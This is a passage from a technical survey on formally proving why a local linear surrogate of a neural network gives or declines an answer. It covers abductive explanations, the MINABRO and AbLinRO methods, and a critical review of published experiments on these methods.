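Two earlier papers use conformal methods to measure agreement with a model, and neither needs true labels. *Consistent Accelerated Inference via Confident Adaptive Transformers* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2021) guarantees, with a chosen probability, that a network that stops early gives the same answer as the full network. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses calibration to find parts of an image that are enough to preserve a network's prediction.

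### A separate model for declining

Schuster and colleagues train a second small model to predict whether the early layer's answer will match the final one, and then calibrate its threshold. They do this instead of relying on the early layer's own confidence, which can be a poor guide. A surrogate could have a similar rejector that uses both the applicant's features and the surrogate's score.

Mohri and colleagues show how to train a rejector when the predictor is already fixed. The loss is 1 when the rejector lets a wrong answer through and $c$ when it declines. They replace this loss with a smooth function that is easier to minimize and fixes the rejection threshold at zero. Their task was editing sentences so that they make sense out of context, and people had to label 2,000 examples. At half the original error rate, their method answered about 25% more cases than the competing methods.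 A surrogate's rejector would need no human labels, since running the network shows whether the surrogate is right. But each surrogate would need its own rejector, and if the surrogate and the network agree on every sample, there are no failures to learn from. Training the rejector to predict $|f - g|$ would avoid that problem. Franc and colleagues analyze a similar approach, in which a second model learns to predict the first one's loss.

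In the three-feature example, the ideal rejector declines when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. That removes 12.5% of the box of half-width 0.2, and on the rest, the surrogate has the right class, score and slopes. The condition is linear, but it points in a different direction from the surrogate, so no pair of thresholds on $g$ could reproduce it. Real networks have many bends, and a learned rejector would only approximate the boundary of the accurate region. It would need its own proof before its acceptances could be treated as guaranteed.

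A trust region is a cruder rejector of the same type, in which the surrogate declines every input outside the box, whatever its score. The thresholds from the error bound also require this rule, because the bound doesn't apply outside the box. Hendrickx and colleagues call a similar rule novelty rejection, where a model declines inputs that are too unlike its training data. If the bank limits the box to a half-width of 0.1, the three-feature surrogate is exact and needs almost no band, but it covers only one eighth of the volume of the larger box. The rejector at the bend keeps seven eighths.

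One advantage of a band in the score is that existing proofs for linear models with a reject option apply to it unchanged. A trust region keeps most of this simplicity because it only narrows the limits on each feature, but a curved rejector would lose it.

### Two reasons for one rejection

Fernandes and Rocha want a rejection to indicate either that the surrogate can't follow the network or that the network itself is uncertain. The thresholds from the error bound mix the two. A tangent matches the network at $x_0$, so it declines there exactly when

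$$-b \le f(x_0) \le -a$$

The middle term depends on the network's score at $x_0$, and the outer terms depend on how much the network curves elsewhere in the box. At a half-width of 0.25, the surrogate declines $x_0$ because the upper threshold is 0.9, even though the network's score is still 0.65. Another applicant might have a network score of 0.05 in a box where the surrogate's error is at most 0.1. The surrogate could decline her too, but mainly because her score is close to zero.

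Shrinking the box doesn't separate the two cases. The worst error of a tangent falls to zero with the half-width, so a small enough box restores the answer for both applicants, provided the network's score isn't exactly zero. The second applicant would then get a definite answer on which the network is hardly more decided than before. (A fitted surrogate can be wrong at $x_0$ itself, and then even the smallest box may not help.)

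Hendrickx and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for systems with several rejectors. If their regions overlap and the system declines whenever any of them rejects, no one can tell afterwards which reason applied. They suggest checking the reasons in a fixed order. For $x_0$, the bank can do this by running the network once and comparing $|f(x_0)|$ with a margin $m$, below which it treats the network's decision as uncertain. If the score is inside the margin, that uncertainty is the reason for declining. If the score is outside the margin and the surrogate still declines, the reason is the error bound. Chow's criterion is suitable for choosing $m$ because the bank can apply it to the network using true repayment records.

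For the neighbours, the bank has a bound but no individual network scores. The same arithmetic that gave the thresholds extends to the margin. This is again a derivation that nobody seems to have tested. If the surrogate answers only when

$$g(x) > m - a \quad\text{or}\quad g(x) < -m - b$$

then the network's score is outside the margin for every answered input. Conversely, if

$$-m - a \le g(x) \le m - b$$

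the network's score must be inside the margin, and the bank can truthfully give the network's uncertainty as the reason.

With $r = 0.15$ and $m = 0.2$, the three-feature surrogate answers above 0.5 and below −0.2. Scores from 0.1 to 0.2 prove that the network is undecided. For the other declined scores, from −0.2 to 0.1 and from 0.2 to 0.5, the bound doesn't show which reason applies. The middle zone exists only if the range of possible errors, $b - a$, is at most $2m$, which is 0.4 here. At $r = 0.2$ the range is 0.6, so no surrogate score can prove that the network is undecided. The bank would have to run the network on each declined neighbour to check.

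## Proving why the surrogate gives an answer

The thresholds determine whether the surrogate gives an answer. To explain an answer, the bank looks for a few of the applicant's details that guarantee it, meaning that anyone in the box who shares those details gets the same answer from the surrogate. For a linear surrogate, finding the shortest list of such details takes little more than sorting. The guarantee applies to the surrogate and does not necessarily extend to the network.

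### What an explanation has to guarantee

Let $B$ be the box around $x_0$ and $C(x)$ the surrogate's output for $x$. A set $S$ of features is sufficient if

$$\text{for every } x \in B:\quad \big(x_i = x_{0,i} \text{ for all } i \in S\big) \;\Rightarrow\; C(x) = C(x_0)$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. Without this removal condition, the complete list of an applicant's details would always count as an explanation. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) uses the term "weak abductive explanation" for a sufficient set that may contain unnecessary features.

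Abduction is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would explain it. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied it to classifiers. They treat the model as the background theory, the prediction as the observation and the feature values as the hypotheses, then look for a small set of values that, given the model, logically implies the prediction. Shih, Choi and Darwiche had already computed such explanations for Bayesian network classifiers, but their method first converts the classifier into another form, which can be exponentially large.

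Fixing more features leaves fewer possible inputs, so a sufficient set stays sufficient when a feature is added. If no single feature can be removed from a sufficient set without making it insufficient, then no group of features can be removed either, so an analyst only has to test features one at a time.

The same answer can have explanations of different lengths. Suppose that a good loan history alone guarantees approval, and so do a high income and a job together. Nothing can be removed from either set without losing the guarantee, so both are subset-minimal, but only the loan history is a minimum-size explanation. For neural networks, Ignatiev and colleagues found that minimum-size explanations took much longer to compute and were usually only a little shorter, so they considered subset-minimal ones the better choice.

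### Why the weights are not enough

An analyst might expect the features with the largest weights to form the explanation. Rocha Filho and colleagues give a counterexample with two features, each between 0 and 1, and a boundary at zero:

$$g = -0.8x_1 + 2x_2 + 0.05$$

The input (0.0526, 0.3) has a score of about 0.61, so the answer is positive. If the first feature stays at 0.0526, the second can fall to 0 and the score is still 0.008. If the second feature stays at 0.3 and the first rises to 1, the score drops to −0.15. The first feature is therefore a complete explanation by itself, although its weight is less than half the size of the second feature's.

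A feature can lower the score by at most the size of its weight multiplied by the distance it can move in the direction that lowers the score. The first feature can rise by 0.947, which would lower the score by 0.76 points. The second can fall by only 0.3, which would lower it by 0.6.

Rocha Filho and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier trained on measurements of iris flowers. The first measurement had the smallest of the four weights in magnitude, 0.87, and the second had a weight of −1.42. For one flower in the negative class, the explanation included the first measurement and left out the second. The second could raise the score only by falling. It was already at 0.058, so it could add at most 0.08, while the first could add 0.82.

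This objection is weaker for a surrogate in a box of half-width $r$. Every feature can move the same distance, so ranking features by the size of their weights puts them in the right order, unless some are at the edge of their permitted range. For example, if an applicant has no capital gains and the weight for capital gains is positive, that feature can't decrease and lower her score, so no explanation of her approval needs it, however large the weight. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how many features are enough.

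### Dropping features one at a time

Rocha Filho and colleagues use an algorithm from Ignatiev and colleagues that begins with all the applicant's details and tries to discard each in turn. For a positive answer, it works like this:

1. Put every feature in $S$.
2. Take one feature out of $S$.
3. Ask a linear programming solver for an input in the box that matches $x_0$ on the features left in $S$ but has $g(x) \le t_+$.
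4. If no such input exists, leave the feature out. If the solver finds one, put the feature back.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 once for each of the other features, then return $S$.

Here the solver only has to decide whether a list of linear inequalities has a solution, which takes polynomial time. Any input it finds is a counterexample: a neighbouring input that has the same values for the remaining features but doesn't get a positive answer. One pass over the features is enough, because a feature that was necessary when $S$ was larger is still necessary after $S$ has shrunk.

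In the three-feature example, the tangent is $g = 2x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - 0.45$. With $r = 0.15$ and $t_+ = 0.3$, the surrogate gives $x_0 = (0.6, 0.2, 0.3)$ a score of 0.65 and answers "positive". Suppose the algorithm tests $x_1$ first. With the other two features fixed, the score can't fall below 0.35, which is above $t_+$, so the algorithm drops $x_1$. Dropping $x_2$ as well would let the score fall to 0.20, so it keeps $x_2$. It keeps $x_3$ for the same reason, and the result is $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

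If the algorithm starts with $x_2$, it drops both $x_2$ and $x_3$ and returns $\{x_1\}$. Both results are correct and subset-minimal, but one is twice as long. Of the six possible orders, the two that begin with $x_1$ give the longer explanation.

Ignatiev and colleagues noticed that the order in which they tried to drop pixels affected the explanations for pictures of handwritten digits. When they went from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation kept the lower part of the picture. This explanation was logically correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognized the digit. They suggest starting with the pixels farthest from the center, since the important part of a picture is usually in the middle.

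### Adding features in order of gain

Fernandes and Rocha developed MINABRO for linear models with a reject option. The method starts with no features and adds them. For positive and negative answers, it adapts an algorithm that Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020), proved optimal for linear classifiers without a reject option.

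Let feature $j$ vary between $l_j$ and $u_j$. (In Fernandes and Rocha's experiments this is the whole range from 0 to 1. For a surrogate it is the width of the box.) The least that the feature can contribute to the score is

$$\alpha_j = \min(w_j l_j,\; w_j u_j)$$

A feature with a positive weight contributes least at its lower limit, and one with a negative weight at its upper limit. With nothing fixed, the worst-case score is $b$ plus the sum of these contributions. Fixing feature $j$ replaces $\alpha_j$ with the applicant's actual contribution, $w_j x_{0,j}$, and so raises the worst-case score by a gain of

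$$\delta_j = w_j x_{0,j} - \alpha_j \;\ge\; 0$$

The worst-case score with a set $S$ fixed is therefore

$$s_{\min}(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j + \sum_{j \in S} \delta_j$$

The set $S$ guarantees a positive answer exactly when $s_{\min}(S)$ is above $t_+$. MINABRO sorts the features by gain, largest first, and adds them until the worst-case score reaches the threshold.

In the example, the worst neighbour is (0.45, 0.05, 0.45), with a score of 0.05. Fixing $x_1$ adds 0.30 to this score, and fixing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ adds 0.15. The method fixes $x_1$ first, which raises the worst-case score to 0.35, then stops and returns $\{x_1\}$.

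If the method stops after $k$ features, no shorter explanation exists. The $k-1$ largest gains together did not reach the threshold, and no other set of $k-1$ or fewer features has a larger total gain. Calculating the $n$ gains takes $O(n)$ time and sorting them takes $O(n \log n)$, so the total time is $O(n \log n)$.

For a negative answer, the method uses the highest possible score instead of the lowest and adds features until that score is low enough for $t_-$.

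Fernandes and Rocha's definitions are slightly inconsistent. Their classifier outputs "positive" only for scores above $t_+$, but their explanations allow a worst-case score of exactly $t_+$, at which the classifier gives no answer. Requiring the worst-case score to be strictly above $t_+$ fixes this without affecting the proof.

The deletion algorithm can also find the shortest explanation of a linear model if it tries dropping the features with the smallest gains first. Once it reaches a feature it can't drop, it can't drop any with larger gains either, so it ends with the same set as MINABRO.

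### Yes-or-no features and stronger guarantees

Marques-Silva and colleagues also cover features whose values are categories instead of numbers, such as whether the applicant has a job. The gain is then the contribution of her category minus the lowest contribution of any category. In their example, a classifier predicts whether a listener is young based on which of four radio stations she likes. The gains are 6.43, 5.90, 0 and 2.49, and the gains of the features in an explanation must total more than 12.26. Liking the first station and disliking the second give 12.33, which is just enough. The third gain is zero because the listener likes a station that is far more popular with older people, which already counts against the prediction, so changing that answer could only help.

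The sorted list also shows how much a longer explanation would strengthen the guarantee. Chagas and colleagues call the worst-case score of an explanation its Minimum Confidence Threshold and let the user request a higher one, up to the score of the explained input. For boosted trees, they recompute the explanation from scratch for each new threshold, because a different explanation of the same size may guarantee a higher score. They found such an explanation for 1% to 34% of inputs, depending on the dataset and class.

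A linear model doesn't need this step. The first $k$ features on the list have the highest worst-case score of any set of $k$ features, so a bank that wants a stronger guarantee can continue down the list. In the example, adding $x_2$ to $x_1$ raises the guaranteed score from 0.35 to 0.50.

### What makes the linear case easy

Finding the smallest set of features with enough total gain is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when some items count more than others. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that sorting solves it here because every feature counts the same. If the bank preferred details that an applicant can easily check, and counted each of the others as two, sorting could miss the best set.

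*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is, for several types of model with yes-or-no features, to check that a set of features is sufficient for the model's answer and to find the smallest such set. For a linear model, both tasks take polynomial time. For a ReLU network, checking a set is coNP-complete, which is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Finding the smallest set is harder still, and researchers believe it would remain intractable even with an instant solver for NP problems. Finding the smallest set is NP-complete even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

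Some analyses are hard even for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also asked how many inputs get a positive answer when some features are fixed. Counting these inputs exactly is as hard for a linear model as for a network, but a good approximation is feasible only for the linear model. So the bank can easily prove that a few details guarantee approval for all neighbours who share them, but if they don't guarantee it, the bank may have to estimate the proportion of those neighbours who are approved.

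The calculation also assumes that each feature can take its worst value regardless of the others. This assumption fails if the bank excludes impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Suppose that in the example $x_3$ can never exceed $x_2$ by more than 0.2. The worst-case score is then 0.25 with nothing fixed. Fixing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone doesn't change it, but fixing both raises it to 0.35. A feature's gain now depends on which others are fixed, so the analyst can't sort the features by gain. The deletion algorithm still works because the solver can include the extra constraint, but it guarantees only a subset-minimal explanation.

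### Choosing among many explanations

Marques-Silva and colleagues show how to list every subset-minimal explanation of a linear classifier. The search tries both including and excluding each feature, in order from largest gain to smallest. It stops along a branch once the chosen features are sufficient, or if the remaining gains can't reach the target. The last feature added has the smallest gain in the set. Since the set was insufficient without that feature, it would also be insufficient without any of the others, so every set the search returns is subset-minimal.

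In the three-feature example, including $x_1$ immediately gives the first explanation. Excluding $x_1$ gives the second, $\{x_2, x_3\}$. Excluding both $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves too little gain, so there are only two explanations.

There are usually many more explanations. Marques-Silva and colleagues explained 94,174 inputs from 37 datasets with naive Bayes classifiers, which are linear in this sense, and found an average of about 29,000 explanations per input, even though they stopped counting at a million for each input. With that many to choose from, a bank could truthfully give two applicants with the same details different explanations, one based on income and the other on age. Always giving an explanation of the smallest possible size narrows the choice, but several can tie for smallest.

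Shorter explanations can also apply to more people. If "$x_1 = 0.6$" requires an exact match, it covers almost none of the box. Marques-Silva and colleagues instead treat a fixed number as a one-sided limit. Raising $x_1$ only raises the surrogate's score, so the proof also holds for "$x_1$ is at least 0.6", which covers half the box. The longer explanation becomes "$x_2$ is at least 0.2 and $x_3$ is at most 0.3", which covers a quarter.

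The shorter explanation's worst-case score, 0.35, also exceeds the threshold of 0.3, so the limit on $x_1$ can be as low as 0.575. Any neighbour with $x_1$ above that limit gets a positive answer, which raises coverage to 58% of the box. Rocha Filho and colleagues leave such ranges to future work, but computing one for a single feature takes only a division.

### The size of the box

A larger box makes a proof harder because the unfixed features can lower the score further and the threshold from the error bound usually rises. The table shows the results of the greedy method for $x_0$ in boxes of different sizes, with thresholds derived from the tangent's worst error.

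| Half-width $r$ | $t_+$ | Worst score, nothing fixed | $x_1$ fixed | $x_1$ and $x_2$ fixed | All fixed | Minimum-size explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | no features |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | $x_1$ |
| 0.175 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.65 | $x_1$ with $x_2$ or $x_3$ |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.65 | all three |

At a half-width of 0.1, the explanation is empty. Every neighbour in the box gets a positive answer, so none of the applicant's features is needed to guarantee it. This is a strong result, but it doesn't give her a reason. At 0.2, the explanation lists all her features, which is hardly more useful. Only half-widths between 0.125 and about 0.18 give an explanation with one or two features, and beyond about 0.208 the surrogate gives no answer.

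The exact limits are specific to this network, but a very small box will give an empty explanation for any applicant whose score is clearly above the threshold. If a bank shrinks the box to get a definite answer for an applicant, it may be unable to explain that answer to her.

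## Proving why the surrogate declines

A proof of a rejection must show that, whatever values the unfixed features take, the score neither rises above $t_+$, where the surrogate would answer "positive", nor falls below $t_-$, where it would answer "negative". A proof of a positive answer only has to show that every neighbour's score stays above $t_+$.

In the three-feature example with a half-width of 0.3, the thresholds from the error bound make the surrogate decline at scores from 0 to 1.2, which include the 0.65 of $x_0$. The table shows which scores a neighbour can reach if she shares some of the applicant's values. (Since $x_2$ can't be negative, it varies from 0 to 0.5. The other two features vary by the full 0.3 in each direction.)

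| Fixed features | Lowest score | Highest score | Always declined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.45 | 1.85 | no |
| $x_1$ | 0.15 | 1.25 | no |
| $x_2$ | −0.25 | 1.55 | no |
| $x_3$ | −0.15 | 1.55 | no |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 0.35 | 0.95 | yes |
| $x_1$, $x_3$ | 0.45 | 0.95 | yes |
| $x_2$, $x_3$ | 0.05 | 1.25 | no |

No single feature is enough, although $x_1$ misses by only 0.05. Two of the pairs work, so this rejection has two minimum-size explanations.

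### Two constraints in one program

For rejections, Fernandes and Rocha's method, MINABRO, uses a 0-1 integer program, an optimization problem whose variables can only be 0 or 1. The variable $z_j$ is 1 if the explanation fixes feature $j$ and 0 if it leaves the feature free. Let $\alpha_j^{\max}$ and $\alpha_j^{\min}$ be the most and the least that feature $j$ can contribute to the score, and $\beta_j = w_j x_{0,j}$ its contribution for the applicant. The program is

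$$\min \sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} b + \sum_j \alpha_j^{\max} + \sum_j z_j(\beta_j - \alpha_j^{\max}) \le t_+ \\ b + \sum_j \alpha_j^{\min} + \sum_j z_j(\beta_j - \alpha_j^{\min}) \ge t_- \end{cases}$$

If every $z_j$ is 0, the left-hand sides are the highest and lowest scores in the whole box. Changing a $z_j$ to 1 replaces that feature's worst-case contribution with the applicant's own. In the example the constraints are

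$$1.85 - 0.6z_1 - 0.3z_2 - 0.3z_3 \le 1.2, \qquad -0.45 + 0.6z_1 + 0.2z_2 + 0.3z_3 \ge 0$$

A solver looks for the solution with the fewest variables set to 1. The two constraints are exactly the conditions for a proof of rejection, so the solution is a minimum-size explanation.

MINABRO needs no solver for positive and negative answers, because it can sort the features by gain and add them in order. In a rejection, each feature has two gains: the amount by which fixing it lowers the highest score, and the amount by which fixing it raises the lowest. Sorting by one gain can give a different order from sorting by the other. Take a made-up surrogate whose features all run from 0 to 1,

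$$g = 0.6\cdot\text{income} + 0.6\cdot\text{savings} + 0.8\cdot\text{time in job} - 1$$

and let it decline between −0.45 and 0.45. An applicant with an income of 1/6, savings of 5/6 and a time in job of 1/2 has a score of 0. With nothing fixed, the score can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so each side needs a total gain of 0.55.

| Feature | Lowers the highest score by | Raises the lowest score by |
|---|---|---|
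| Income | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Savings | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Time in job | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Income and savings together gain 0.6 on both sides, which is enough. Sorting misses this pair because time in job is second on each list, and first if the analyst sorts by the sum of the two gains. Pairing time in job with either of the others leaves one side at 0.5, so all three orders fix every feature, even though the shortest explanation leaves out the feature with the largest weight.

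A local surrogate often avoids this problem. If feature $j$ can move by the full $r$ in both directions, both its gains are $|w_j|r$. When this is true of every feature, the two lists are identical and sorting works again. The difficulty comes only from features at the edge of their range, like $x_2$ in the first example, and from yes-or-no features, which can change in only one direction. If there are few of these, an analyst can try every combination of them and sort the rest. In Fernandes and Rocha's experiments, where each feature has its full range from 0 to 1, the two gains usually differ.

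### Hard in theory, quick in practice

We can also start with every feature fixed and ask how many can be freed. The applicant's score has room of $t_+ - g(x_0)$ above it and $g(x_0) - t_-$ below it, and each freed feature uses up part of both. In the first example, the room is 0.55 above and 0.65 below. Freeing $x_1$ would use 0.6 above, which is more than the 0.55 available, so every explanation must include $x_1$.

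This is a knapsack problem with two limits in which every item has the same value. *Multistage Knapsack* (2019) describes it as a known NP-complete problem, so Fernandes and Rocha are right to call the rejection case NP-hard.

The same paper also cites a result that explains why the hardness may not matter much. If features could be partly free, the problem would be an ordinary linear program with an optimal solution in which at most two features are partly free. Suppose $N$ features are completely free in that solution. The fractions add up to less than 2, so no explanation can free more than $N+1$ features. Fixing the partly free features gives a valid explanation that frees $N$, which is at most one feature longer than the shortest possible. The integer solver then only has to determine whether one more feature can be freed. *An LP with Integrality Gap 1+epsilon for Multidimensional Knapsack*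 (2010) adds that the problem has a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, which is fast when the coefficients are whole numbers of moderate size.

### A wide band makes a short proof

Subtracting one constraint from the other gives a condition that every explanation of a rejection must meet:

$$\sum_{j \text{ free}} |w_j|\,(u_j - l_j) \;\le\; t_+ - t_-$$

The free features together must not be able to move the score by more than the width of the band, so a narrow band needs a long explanation, while a wide one may not.

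When a surrogate's thresholds come from an error bound, the proof of rejection can get shorter as the surrogate becomes less accurate or the bound becomes looser. At a half-width of 0.22, the three-feature surrogate declines to answer when its output is between 0 and 0.72, and the proof has to list all three features. At 0.3, it needs two. At 0.32, the band reaches 1.32, and $x_1$ is enough. With the looser Lipschitz bound of $6r$, the band at a half-width of 0.3 runs from −1.8 to 1.8, and any one of the three features proves the rejection. A short proof may therefore mean only that the verifier's bound was loose.

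### The 2023 experiments and Anchors

Rocha Filho and colleagues published the first method for proving rejections by linear classifiers in September 2023. It tries to drop features one at a time. For a rejection, it runs two linear programs per feature, one to check whether the score can rise above $t_+$ and one to check whether it can fall below $t_-$. As with positive answers, the result depends on the order in which it tries to drop features. At a half-width of 0.32 in the example, the method returns $\{x_2, x_3\}$ instead of $\{x_1\}$ if it tries $x_1$ first.

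They compared it with Anchors, a program that explains any classifier with if-then rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an anchor as a rule that keeps the classifier's output the same with high probability, which they set at 95%. The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything. It then adds one condition at a time, using samples to estimate which addition makes the rule most precise, and stops when the samples show with high confidence that the rule has reached the target. Anchors has no built-in way to handle rejection, so Rocha Filho and colleagues treated it as a third class.

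In the three-feature example, the surrogate declines 83% of neighbours sampled evenly from the box of half-width 0.3. It declines 99.6% of those who share the applicant's $x_1$. Anchors would stop at $x_1$, but a proof needs a second feature to exclude the remaining 0.4%.

The 2023 tests covered six datasets, the largest of which had 60 features. Rocha Filho and colleagues explained every case, including the training data. On the sonar data, their method took 0.86 seconds to explain a positive answer and Anchors took 246, which gave them their headline figure of 286 times faster. For rejections on the same data, their method took 1.27 seconds and Anchors took 258. Rejections took between a quarter and three quarters longer to explain than answers because of the extra linear program.

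Explanations of rejections were long, using about 27 of the 30 features in the breast cancer data and 56 of the 60 in the sonar data. Anchors needed even more, about 30 and 58, and offered no proof. Explanations of positive answers on the breast cancer data were much shorter, with 8 features against 23. The Pima diabetes classifier declined 60% of test cases, the iris classifier declined none, and the wine classifier declined one case in the whole dataset.

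### The 2026 experiments

Fernandes and Rocha compared MINABRO with Anchors and the 2023 method, which they called AbLinRO, on their ten logistic regression classifiers. They lowered the rejection penalty from 0.24 to 0.04 for the credit card data, where the usual value produced no rejections in the test set. The table shows average explanation sizes and the times, in milliseconds, for explaining a rejection. The number of rejections was calculated from the published rates.

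| Dataset | Features | Rejections | Size, answers (MINABRO) | Size, rejections (MINABRO) | Size, rejections (AbLinRO) | Time (MINABRO) | Time (AbLinRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 4 | 242 | 2.86 | 2.60 | 2.73 | 1.5 | 237 |
| Vertebral column | 6 | 35 | 4.34 | 5.06 | 5.06 | 1.6 | 383 |
| Pima diabetes | 8 | 3 | 4.17 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 1.9 | 333 |
| Heart disease | 13 | 38 | 7.15 | 6.84 | 6.61 | 2.0 | 974 |
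| Credit card | 29 | 9 | 15.76 | 17.33 | 20.44 | 2.8 | 1,679 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 34 | 1.69 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1,427 |
| Forest cover | 54 | 83 | 20.06 | 43.57 | 44.51 | 4.8 | 3,360 |
| Spam | 57 | 942 | 28.20 | 44.03 | 48.89 | 5.5 | 3,785 |
| Sonar | 60 | 45 | 42.33 | 39.33 | 48.80 | 5.0 | 4,572 |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 784 | 3 | 253.2 | 533.0 | 573.3 | 167 | 64,727 |

On seven of the ten datasets, rejections needed longer explanations than answers did. Fernandes and Rocha attribute this to the two constraints. When the classifier had to tell a 3 from an 8 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, proving a rejection took more than twice as many pixels as proving an answer.

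MINABRO explained an MNIST rejection almost 400 times faster than AbLinRO, probably because, as Fernandes and Rocha suggest, it calls a solver once instead of repeatedly for each feature. But AbLinRO doesn't need a solver here. The highest and lowest scores are sums, so a program could keep running totals and check each feature with a few additions. In the published timings, AbLinRO takes between 40 and 85 milliseconds per feature on every dataset, which looks more like the time needed to start the solver than to solve anything. A better implementation of AbLinRO might well be as fast as MINABRO. The difference in explanation size is more informative because it doesn't depend on the software. It is about 7% on MNIST and 19% on sonar, and the two methods tie on three datasets.

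Anchors took about five minutes per MNIST digit. Its explanations averaged 0.16 pixels for an answer and had none for a rejection. An empty rule, one with no conditions, can be legitimate. On the credit card data it is more than 95% precise, because the classifier gives nearly every case the same output. On MNIST it can be 95% precise for only one of the three outputs, because it covers every image. Anchors returned it for all three rejected digits and most of the 38 others, so many of those searches must have failed. Fernandes and Rocha also say that the Anchors sampling works poorly with so many features and falls back on trivial explanations.

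### Figures that need care

Two of the rejection averages rest on only three cases each. One is the MNIST average of 533 pixels, which is therefore weak evidence about rejected digits in general. The other is for Pima, where all three rejections needed all eight features. The Pima result is unsurprising given the condition on the band's width, because the classifier rejected only scores between −0.01 and 0.07, and almost any free feature could move the score by more than that.

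Fernandes and Rocha also show a rejected digit for which MINABRO fixed 417 pixels and AbLinRO 495. These counts must come from a different digit or a different run than the three cases that were averaged, because the standard deviation of 9.3 pixels means that none of the three was more than about 13 pixels from the average of 533.

The heart disease row contradicts the theory. A minimum-size explanation can't be longer than another valid explanation of the same case, but MINABRO averages 6.84 features and AbLinRO 6.61, or about 260 features against 251 over 38 rejections. If the two methods treat scores exactly on a threshold differently, that could matter in a rare case, but hardly often enough to add nine features. A programming error, or a difference in the cases or thresholds given to the two methods, seems more likely. The proof that MINABRO finds the shortest explanation is still sound,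 but this discrepancy casts some doubt on the other small differences in the table.

The breast cancer figures changed most between the two papers. Proving a rejection took 27 of the 30 features in 2023 and two in 2026. Two features are enough only if the other 28 together cannot move the score by more than 0.98, the width of the band, so the logistic regression must have put nearly all its weight on very few features. MINABRO and AbLinRO give the same number, which also suggests that the classifier caused the change. How a model spreads its weight can affect the length of a proof far more than the choice of algorithm does.

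### Can several hundred pixels be a reason?

A list of 533 pixels is of little use to a person. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, cite the psychologist George Miller for the view that an explanation with more than nine features is probably too long for people. By that standard, the average explanation of a rejection is too long on five of the ten datasets. The eight features for Pima are within the limit, but they are the patient's whole record.

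Fernandes and Rocha reply that length is "the natural cost of ensuring full fidelity guarantees". They add that the pixels describe how the classifier decides, not what a person sees in the digit, and that some may lie outside the pen stroke because the classifier has learned to use the background. This is a fair defense of the proof's correctness, and an engineer could use such a list to discover that the classifier depends on the background. But giving an individual the reason "these 533 pixels have these values" is close to repeating the input.

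Accepting slightly less certainty can make an explanation much shorter. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, one with a weight of 1,000 and the rest with a weight of 1, which answers "yes" when the total reaches 1,250. For an input with every feature set to "yes", guaranteeing the answer requires fixing the heavy feature and 250 others. Fixing only the heavy feature and setting the others at random still gives the same answer with a probability of at least 0.999999. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) likewise found that making the guarantee even slightly probabilistic simplified explanations considerably on 50 MNIST images.

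Subercaseaux and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for finding short explanations that hold with roughly a chosen probability. The algorithm adds features in a single sorted order, so it works for positive and negative answers but doesn't directly apply to rejections. Like fidelity scores, the probability depends on how the analyst samples the features left out of the explanation.

A local surrogate has two advantages over the classifiers in these experiments. First, its explanations have to hold only within a box around the explained input. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes such "distance-restricted" explanations. The MNIST proofs let every free pixel go from black to white, while a small box allows only slight changes, so more pixels could stay free if the band kept its width. But a surrogate's band usually narrows along with the box, which can cancel the benefit. Second,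 an analyst can limit the number of features. If LIME fits a surrogate with five features, no explanation of its answers or rejections needs more than five, because the rest have no weight. However, limiting the features makes the surrogate match the network less closely, which increases the error bound and leads to more rejections.

Fernandes and Rocha plan instead to replace exact values with ranges. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) defines an inflated explanation as an abductive explanation in which each feature has a set of allowed values, all of which preserve the output. A one-sided range such as "$x_1$ is at least 0.6" can be enough to explain a positive answer, but a rejection usually needs both a lower and an upper bound for each feature.

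Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, propose two ways to compute the ranges. Onestep widens one feature at a time until the output would change, which can leave the next feature no room to vary. For the rejection at a half-width of 0.3, it would let $x_1$ vary from 0.425 to 0.725 but keep $x_2$ fixed at 0.2. Twostep first gives each feature only part of its possible range, then widens them further. If it starts with half, $x_1$ could vary from about 0.47 to 0.69 and $x_2$ from about 0.11 to 0.26. The rejection would apply to about 11% of the box, instead of only to neighbours who match the applicant exactly on both features.

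They tested both methods on support vector classifiers and small neural networks, none with a reject option. The ranges generalized well when there were few features. On a blood donation dataset with four features, the average explanation of the support vector classifier covered about 520 of the 748 cases. Twostep's largest average gain was 73%, but this only raised coverage on a glass dataset from 1.46 cases to 2.52. With many features, the ranges hardly helped. On the breast cancer data, the average explanation of the support vector classifier covered 1.06 cases with Twostep, including the case being explained. Ranges also don't shorten the list, so a rejected digit would still need hundreds of pixels, each with a lower and an upper limit.

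## Whether a proof about the surrogate holds for the network

The applicant wants to know why the network approved her, but the proofs so far are about the surrogate. Even if a proof is correct, a list of details that guarantees the surrogate's answer may not guarantee the network's.

### A correct proof and a wrong conclusion

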